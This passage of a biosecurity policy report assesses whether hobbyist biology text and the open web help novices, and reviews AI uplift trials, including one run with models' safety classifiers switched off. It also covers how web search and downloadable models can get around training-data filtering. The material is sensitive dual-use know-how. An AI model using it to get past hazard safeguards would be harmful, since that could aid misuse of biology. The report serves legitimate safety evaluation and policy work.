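Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, studied a much busier period in 2020, when DIY biologists from many countries gathered on Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform, to work on tests, treatments and protective equipment. They talked mostly on Slack, a workplace chat service, where JOGL had about 600 active members at its peak. The researchers searched the public channels from March to August 2020 for biosafety-related words, analysed about 1,300 pages of material, and interviewed 31 people.

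Most of the projects never got far enough for biosafety to matter, so the channels must contain many plans and few results. Members who discussed safety often linked to guidance from health agencies such as the World Health Organization, which training data would include from other sources anyway. A web crawler would not normally capture the chat, because Slack requires an account.

Muneeb and Ascher (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature*, collected 90,734 questions posted over 15 years on BioStars, a forum where professional biologists discuss analysing biological data on computers. The most common tag, on 12 percent of questions, was for a method of measuring gene activity. About 60 percent of questions had at least one reply, but about 45 percent had no votes, so votes cannot be used to judge the quality of those questions.

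Muneeb and Ascher then had Google's Gemini rewrite the threads as questions and answers, which they used to train a small model. Gemini left about 33,000 questions unanswered. The researchers checked how closely Gemini's text matched the original posts, which would not reveal mistakes in the posts themselves. After training, the model reached 59 percent "conceptual accuracy" on 142 test questions, a figure that does not measure the accuracy of BioStars itself.

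None of these studies measured how often hobbyists' or professionals' posts are correct. Biologists could do this fairly easily for harmless subjects by grading a random sample of answers about, say, failed DNA extractions and testing the disputed ones at the bench. For now, the best reason to think hobbyist text is fairly accurate is the survey respondents' education. This evidence is only indirect, because the people who fill in surveys may not be the people who answer questions.

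### Whether written know-how is enough

Researchers disagree about how much accurate hobbyist text matters. Some argue that forums contain practical knowledge that papers leave out, so a model may learn more from a sound troubleshooting thread than from a manual full of mistakes. Jefferson and colleagues argue that information was never the main obstacle, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge and on the institutions where people acquire it.

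Both sides could cite a test by members of MadLab, a group in Manchester, who compared their home-made DNA-copying machine with an OpenPCR kit and a university's commercial model. They reported that the hardest part was getting the samples into a gel with a micropipette, a hand-held tool for moving tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn.

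This would help anyone whose first attempts fail, and a journal article would probably not mention it. The writers had also done the work themselves, whereas the compiler of an extremist manual may never have tried the recipes he copies. On the first view, people with some training are writing down the weak tacit knowledge that formal texts omit.

For Jefferson and colleagues, however, the example shows the limits of writing, because a reader can learn that pipetting is difficult and still be unable to do it. They add evidence from two studies of student teams in iGEM, an annual competition in which undergraduates engineer living cells with guidance from senior scientists. In one study, a student planned to combine computer modelling with laboratory work but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because the project left no time to learn the basics. In the other, teams failed repeatedly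 with standard DNA parts from a shared registry. Laboratories could not reliably reproduce results that others had described in the standard way.

The second case is stronger evidence because the registry was an attempt to make written descriptions sufficient. Jefferson and colleagues also note that the DIY biologists who do sophisticated experiments tend to be trained biologists already. Eireiner's later interviews are consistent with this. Groups in Canada, Britain and Germany all had trouble training newcomers, and Canadian beginners said they owed a lot to experienced organisers. One of her survey respondents wrote that "you really do have to do it yourself" to get a feel for biology.

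A defender of the first view can answer that needing weeks of practice delays people but doesn't stop them. Community laboratories run classes and put novices next to professionals, so a person can learn hands-on skills without joining a university. The iGEM studies date from around 2009 to 2011, when the tools were less reliable. A half-trained reader who can pipette but doesn't know why a reaction failed may also gain more from a good forum thread than a novice or an expert would.

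These are fair points, but the first supports much of what Jefferson and colleagues argue. If people learn physical skills by standing next to someone in a laboratory, a text corpus does not contain those skills. Other members of the laboratory can also see what a newcomer is doing.

Supporters of synthetic biology promise to turn it into engineering that anyone can do. Jefferson and colleagues also note that worries about misuse should grow if they succeed, but that both the promise and the danger are smaller if craft skill still matters. People who fear misuse by hobbyists have often accepted the promise without question.

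People still disagree about how far know-how about harmless organisms carries over to dangerous ones. Pipetting carries over to almost everything, but every introductory biology course teaches it, so a thread about it fails the fourth test of operationally meaningful text. Knowledge specific to a pathogen would pass that test more easily, but people who work almost entirely at biosafety level 1 have little of it to share. Hobbyist text is probably more accurate than extremist manuals and probably makes models somewhat better at ordinary laboratory troubleshooting. The surveys and forum studies contain no evidence that it helps with pathogens, though trials with novices test the effect of written help more directly.

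### House rules, moderation and the FBI

Community laboratories control members' experiments more tightly than their writing. BioCurious requires everyone, whatever their education, to take a safety orientation before working in its wet laboratory, and a committee reviews requests to use organisms that are not on an approved list. Its code of conduct, which *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* reproduces, limits projects to biosafety level 1 unless noted otherwise and forbids injecting people with anything. At least one laboratory, in Berkeley, allows level 2 work. Directors at Genspace assess each new member and project, and the laboratory recruited an outside advisory board in December 2011.

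These rules affect online text indirectly, because a member who cannot bring a pathogen into the building will have no results with it to post. European and American delegates drafted the movement's two codes of ethics in 2011. Both list transparency as a principle, which favours publication, and the only safety guidance in each is "Adopt safe practices."

The mailing list's early rules mostly covered etiquette. In *List Standards*, posted in June, Daniel C. (2009) proposed borrowing another list's posting policies, and a second member singled out its ban on formatted email and recommended a guide to quoting earlier messages. Such rules do nothing to check facts, but they may help threads pass quality filters, because quoting a whole message adds the kind of repeated lines that FineWeb penalises. DIYbio's FAQ describes the intended members as people "who value openness and safety", but anyone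 can join and post.

DIYbio.org also tried to improve the advice by opening a web page in January 2013 where anyone could ask volunteer professionals safety questions. The answers are some of the best-checked text the movement has produced. The 250-page *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook* (2020) is a much longer example.

JOGL set up a biosafety board in March 2020, within weeks of opening its COVID-19 programme, and the board published 15 pages of guidelines by early April. Some people wanted the board to approve or reject projects. Most board members preferred to advise, because they doubted that the community would accept their authority, had no procedure for appeals, and worried about liability if an approved project hurt someone. JOGL's code of conduct covered harassment and trolling but not unsafe experiments.

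The guidelines had little visible effect on ordinary projects. Wexler and colleagues interviewed 12 project participants, and none mentioned using them. Nine knew about the guidelines, and eight of those nine had received a grant that required them to tick a box saying so.

The guidelines may have mattered more when RaDVaC, the home-made vaccine group, asked about joining JOGL in late 2020. After an informal video call, RaDVaC's members stopped posting on JOGL's Slack. One person remembered JOGL shutting the group down, while another said JOGL had declined to work with the group but hadn't thrown it out. Two interviewees credited the guidelines with making the refusal possible. However, RaDVaC's instructions were on its own website, which JOGL didn't control. Moderators can keep a text from gaining readers or approval on their platform, but a crawler may still find it elsewhere.

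The FBI also relied on persuasion in its dealings with the movement. It met leading DIY biologists at conferences in 2011 and 2012, and paid for people to attend the second. Participants explained their work and the agents explained their concerns. By 2013 most directors of American community laboratories had an FBI contact they could call about suspicious behaviour, according to Grushkin and colleagues. Their account and that of Wexler and colleagues describe briefings and personal contacts, not requests to delete posts. Knowing the FBI was interested may have made some people more careful about what they wrote, but nobody has measured this.

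### The cost of treating hobbyists as a hazard

Press coverage made DIY biology sound far more dangerous than the surveys do. A 2009 *Wall Street Journal* article asked whether biohackers were a threat to national security, and its headline said they were discovering their "inner Frankenstein". A 2012 *New York Times* headline called amateurs the "new fear" in creating a mutant virus. That same year, *The Atlantic* imagined anonymous biohackers in 2016 designing a virus that would pass harmlessly through the population until it killed the American president. *The Scientist* replied that such alarm overestimated what hobbyists could do and underestimated their ethics.

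Brookings says that most DIY biologists have little or no formal training, which seems to conflict with both surveys. Brookings and the surveys may each be partly right, because a count of 30,000 that includes followers will contain many people who have never done lab work, and the surveys mostly reached committed participants. Those participants are also likely to write most of the technical posts.

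Some risk remains. Grushkin and colleagues accepted that a determined person could misuse skills learned in a community laboratory, or deceive other members into helping. They expected the question to need revisiting as members became more capable, and proposed agreeing on benchmarks for when oversight should tighten. Among the hobbyists, 75 percent opposed additional government oversight in 2013, but only 57 percent ruled it out for the future.

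Treating all DIY biology text as hazardous would remove a good deal of useful training data. A biosafety handbook has to name hazards to warn about them, so a filter based on scientific terms could easily flag it, just as the Deep Ignorance filter flagged harmless questions on Stack Exchange. A model trained without such material might be worse at telling a beginner how to sterilise a culture before throwing it away. Removing this text would also hurt teaching, since 41 percent of the 2013 respondents called their projects educational, more than chose any other category.

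Suspicion can also make the community harder to observe. Some people have argued that heavier oversight would drive hobbyists to work in secret, and Grushkin and colleagues' argument that other members would notice someone behaving dangerously depends largely on the community being open. People who expect others to treat their questions as evidence of a plot have good reason to ask them in private chats, where no biosafety volunteer or worried colleague will see them.

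## Trials of what novices can do with the open web

Surveys of hobbyists show who writes about practical biology, but not what a novice can do with the text. Several trials of whether chatbots help people do biology come closer, because they include a comparison group without chatbots. That group usually gets the ordinary internet, including papers, videos and forum threads, so its results indicate how far people get with the kind of open material that crawlers copy for training.

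The gap between the groups measures what a model adds to the web. A small gap could mean that the web already supplies what the model does, or that neither helps much. None of the trials below had a group without internet access, so any estimate of the web's own value has to come from how well the comparison group did.

### Attack plans on paper

The research organisation RAND published one of the first such studies in 2024. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large). Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a very large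 effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant.

Both results are about early models. They suggest that those models gave people little help beyond what the web already provided, but they don't show whether the web itself was very useful or nearly useless.

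Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, later ran a much larger study of this kind on a model the company had not yet released. The study had 527 participants across four types of weapon, with about 140 assigned to biology. Participants in the biology group had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The model was compared with a traditional search engine. Gupta and colleagues count community forums among the public resources that a model has to improve on.

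They found no material uplift for biology. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model gave the model-assisted biological plans, on average, a 7 percent chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties. The model could still have had a modest effect, because a gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revisions of existing plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are expert guesses.

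### The 2026 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested how well novices could do hands-on laboratory work. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety classifiers switched off.

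The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work alone, find a procedure, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. All five tasks used low-risk materials, and three formed a "core" sequence that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

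The table shows the rounded success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* alongside the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed for the internet group when they planned the trial.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Actual, internet only | Actual, internet and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | – | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 53% | 55% | 69% |
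| Assembling DNA (core) | 58.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 42% | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | – | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 19% | 7% | 5% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core sequence, which were too few to determine much about the models' effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with models, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that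 the researchers tracked.

The internet-only column is more relevant to open text. With only the web, more than half the novices kept cells alive through several generations, a skill people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues call this success rate "much higher at baseline than anticipated", although it is close to their own planning figure. Success rates for assembling DNA and producing the virus were far lower than they had assumed.

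One of the trial's organisers, in reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), thinks this baseline is among the trial's most useful results because experts had disagreed about what novices could do unaided. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core sequence, and both predictions were too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk varied much less after they saw the results and one another's forecasts.

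Individual results also varied widely around the average. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. At least five did both, though fewer than two would be expected to if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a few novices can make substantial progress with the open web while most make little or none. A security agency would care more about those few than about the average.

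### Videos, forums and searches

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and weak evidence suggests it may have affected results. In the internet group, an increase of one standard deviation in YouTube searches was associated with 1.62 times the odds of keeping cells alive, although the interval, 0.99 to 2.67, just includes no effect. In the model group, the figure was 1.08. The difference between the two groups' figures was not statistically significant, and people who search more may also be more persistent.

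If videos accounted for much of the internet group's performance, its results overstate what a language model could learn from web text. A video can show what healthy cells look like, but a text crawler gets only the title, the comments and perhaps a transcript.

Participants could read forums but not post, comment or vote. They therefore could not describe a failed experiment and get an answer about it, which is much of what makes a forum useful to an ordinary visitor. But the restriction is right for judging training data, because a model trained on old threads also gets only what people have already written.

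The group with models made fewer web searches and spent more time with the models than on any single website. Between the second and eighth weeks, its members became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

### One comparison in numbers

Keeping cells alive is the best task for comparing the two groups because enough people succeeded in both. In the internet group, 42 of 76 people (55.3 percent) succeeded, compared with 53 of 77 (68.8 percent) in the model group. The difference is 13.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.8 to 28.1. The models probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or with a gain twice as large.

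Estimating the web's contribution requires a guess at how a group with neither the internet nor a model would have done. It is plausible that nobody in such a group would have succeeded, since they would have had a goal and an inventory but no instructions. If so, the web accounts for all of the internet group's 55 points (between 44 and 66 allowing for sampling error), and about four-fifths of the model group's success rate was available without a model.

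The 55-point figure is a generous estimate of the web's value, since some people may have learned more from repeated attempts than from anything they read. It is much too high for forums alone, because it also covers videos, textbooks, papers and manufacturers' instructions.

A trial could isolate the effect of forums by blocking them for one group, but it would have to be very large. If blocking them lowered the success rate from 55 to 50 percent, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. That is about twenty times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and METR puts the cost of their trial at $1.9 million. A cheaper approach would be to record which pages people had open just before they solved a problem, though this would show only what they consulted, not whether they could have succeeded without it.

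### The computer-based novice study

Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues did all the tasks on a computer. Ten had no science background and held degrees in subjects such as English and film. They answered questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer exercises, usually one each. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours. The web-only condition excluded AI summaries in search results.

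The claim that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate is based on a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, a ratio closer to three and a half. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would indicate no effect, whereas the main result of the laboratory trial was not clearly different from no effect.

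On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with only the web got 5.1 percent of questions right, compared with 27.7 percent for novices with AI models. An answer counted only if it identified every true statement in a list, so random guessing would score about 6 percent on a list of four statements and much less on longer ones. The web-only group's scores stayed largely flat as participants spent more time working.

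Experts, who could also use the web but not models or colleagues, scored 22.2 percent on this test. They had at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had 90. On a test about handling human pathogens, experts scored 31.0 percent, web-only novices 10.4 percent and novices with models 41.3 percent. Some of the experts' lead over web-only novices came from what they already knew. The lead also suggests that open text is much more useful to readers who know what to search for and which answers to distrust, since a novice may find the right forum thread without recognising it.

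In one exercise, the web-only group scored higher than the group with models, 58 percent to 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key published paper at the start, and they suggest that participants therefore had to read the source but not search for it. If so, much of the models' advantage elsewhere came from finding or already knowing the right source. This is weak evidence, because the exercise had only about 15 participants, the researchers accidentally left out part of their instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

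### Why computer and laboratory results differ

Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the difference.

A simpler explanation is that a novice can copy the answer to a computer task without understanding it, but still has to do the work in a laboratory. On one molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49 percent and novices using models scored 25 percent, so the novices would have done better to submit that model's answers unchanged. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

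The comparison groups also had very different baselines. Keeping cells alive is a routine skill that thousands of web pages and videos explain, so the internet group did well, which left less room for a model to improve on its results. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, took their questions from tests meant to be difficult, some of which covered problems that few people ever write down. How useful the open web appears therefore depends partly on how well people have documented the task.

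Tacit knowledge, the usual explanation for poor results in the laboratory, no longer seems to explain them fully. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND analysed participants' conversations with the models in the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that people with models in the DNA task requested materials sooner but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger gap between people with and without models.

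*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's inexperience. The internet group's success with cells gives this some support, since many novices learned a hands-on skill without a teacher. The group's results on the other two core tasks support the opposite view, at least for people with eight weeks to learn.

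### What the comparison groups leave out

None of these studies had a group restricted to forums or to extremist manuals. Participants in the internet groups could use anything they found online, so they had little reason to rely on a manual. The trials therefore do not show whether a manual would help or mislead a novice who trusted it.

The participants also differ from the people who worry security agencies. Most were students or paid staff, working legally and under supervision. An extremist might be more motivated, but would have to work in secret and find the kind of equipment and materials that Hong and colleagues supplied to participants. A long-term hobbyist would have years of practice and could ask other members of a community laboratory for help. Although eight weeks is long for a trial, it gave participants little time to learn laboratory work.

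The tasks were safe substitutes, and participants did them as separate exercises. Hong and colleagues point out that success at all three does not mean that someone could set up a laboratory and complete a whole project. Failure is also only partly reassuring, because a person who failed in August might have succeeded in October.

The models in these studies have aged fastest. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, according to METR, and those in use in December 2026 are considerably stronger. The internet-only results should stay relevant for longer because web pages about routine techniques change slowly. But a web without AI is becoming an artificial condition. Hong and colleagues had to block both chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and four of their 76 internet-only participants still reported occasionally using AI to study.

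### Web search as a limit on training-data filtering

A model can learn the contents of a forum thread during training, or it can read the thread when a user asks a question, if it has a search tool that fetches pages and adds them to the prompt. Filtering the training data affects only what the model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model with web access may recover much of what the filter removed.

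In the novice studies, participants with models always had the web as well, and in the computer-based study they also had Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. The gain that Zhang and colleagues measured therefore combines the effects of what the models learned in training and what they or their users looked up. Filtering the training data might have removed much of that gain or almost none of it.

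The web-only novices could search for up to 90 minutes per question and still got only about one virology question in twenty right. This is a reason to doubt O'Brien and colleagues' argument that a model's searches add little because users could run them themselves. Novices can evidently fail to find or understand pages that they have access to, and a model with a search tool can help with both.

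Researchers could separate the effect of forum text in training data from the effect of web search by training two versions of a model, one with the relevant forum threads and one without them, and testing each with and without search. The tests could use harmless laboratory problems whose solutions appear mainly in those threads. If search closed most of the gap between the two versions, filtering forum text would offer little protection wherever a model has web access.

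Web search might not fully make up for knowledge that filtering removes from a model's training data. A model that has never read about yeast may repeat a wrong reply from a home-brewing thread that a model trained on the subject could recognize as wrong. Filtering could therefore make a model worse at using unreliable pages, even if the model could still copy a clear and correct page. Nobody seems to have tested this with forum text.

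Filtering also remains more useful when the text has disappeared from the web since a crawler copied it, or when people run the model offline.

For text that is still online, a developer that hosts its own model can screen the pages the search tool returns, block particular sites and watch for suspicious queries. A screening classifier trained mostly on scientific papers would have the same trouble with forum threads as a training-data filter does. If the developer releases the model for download, users can connect it to their own unscreened search tool.
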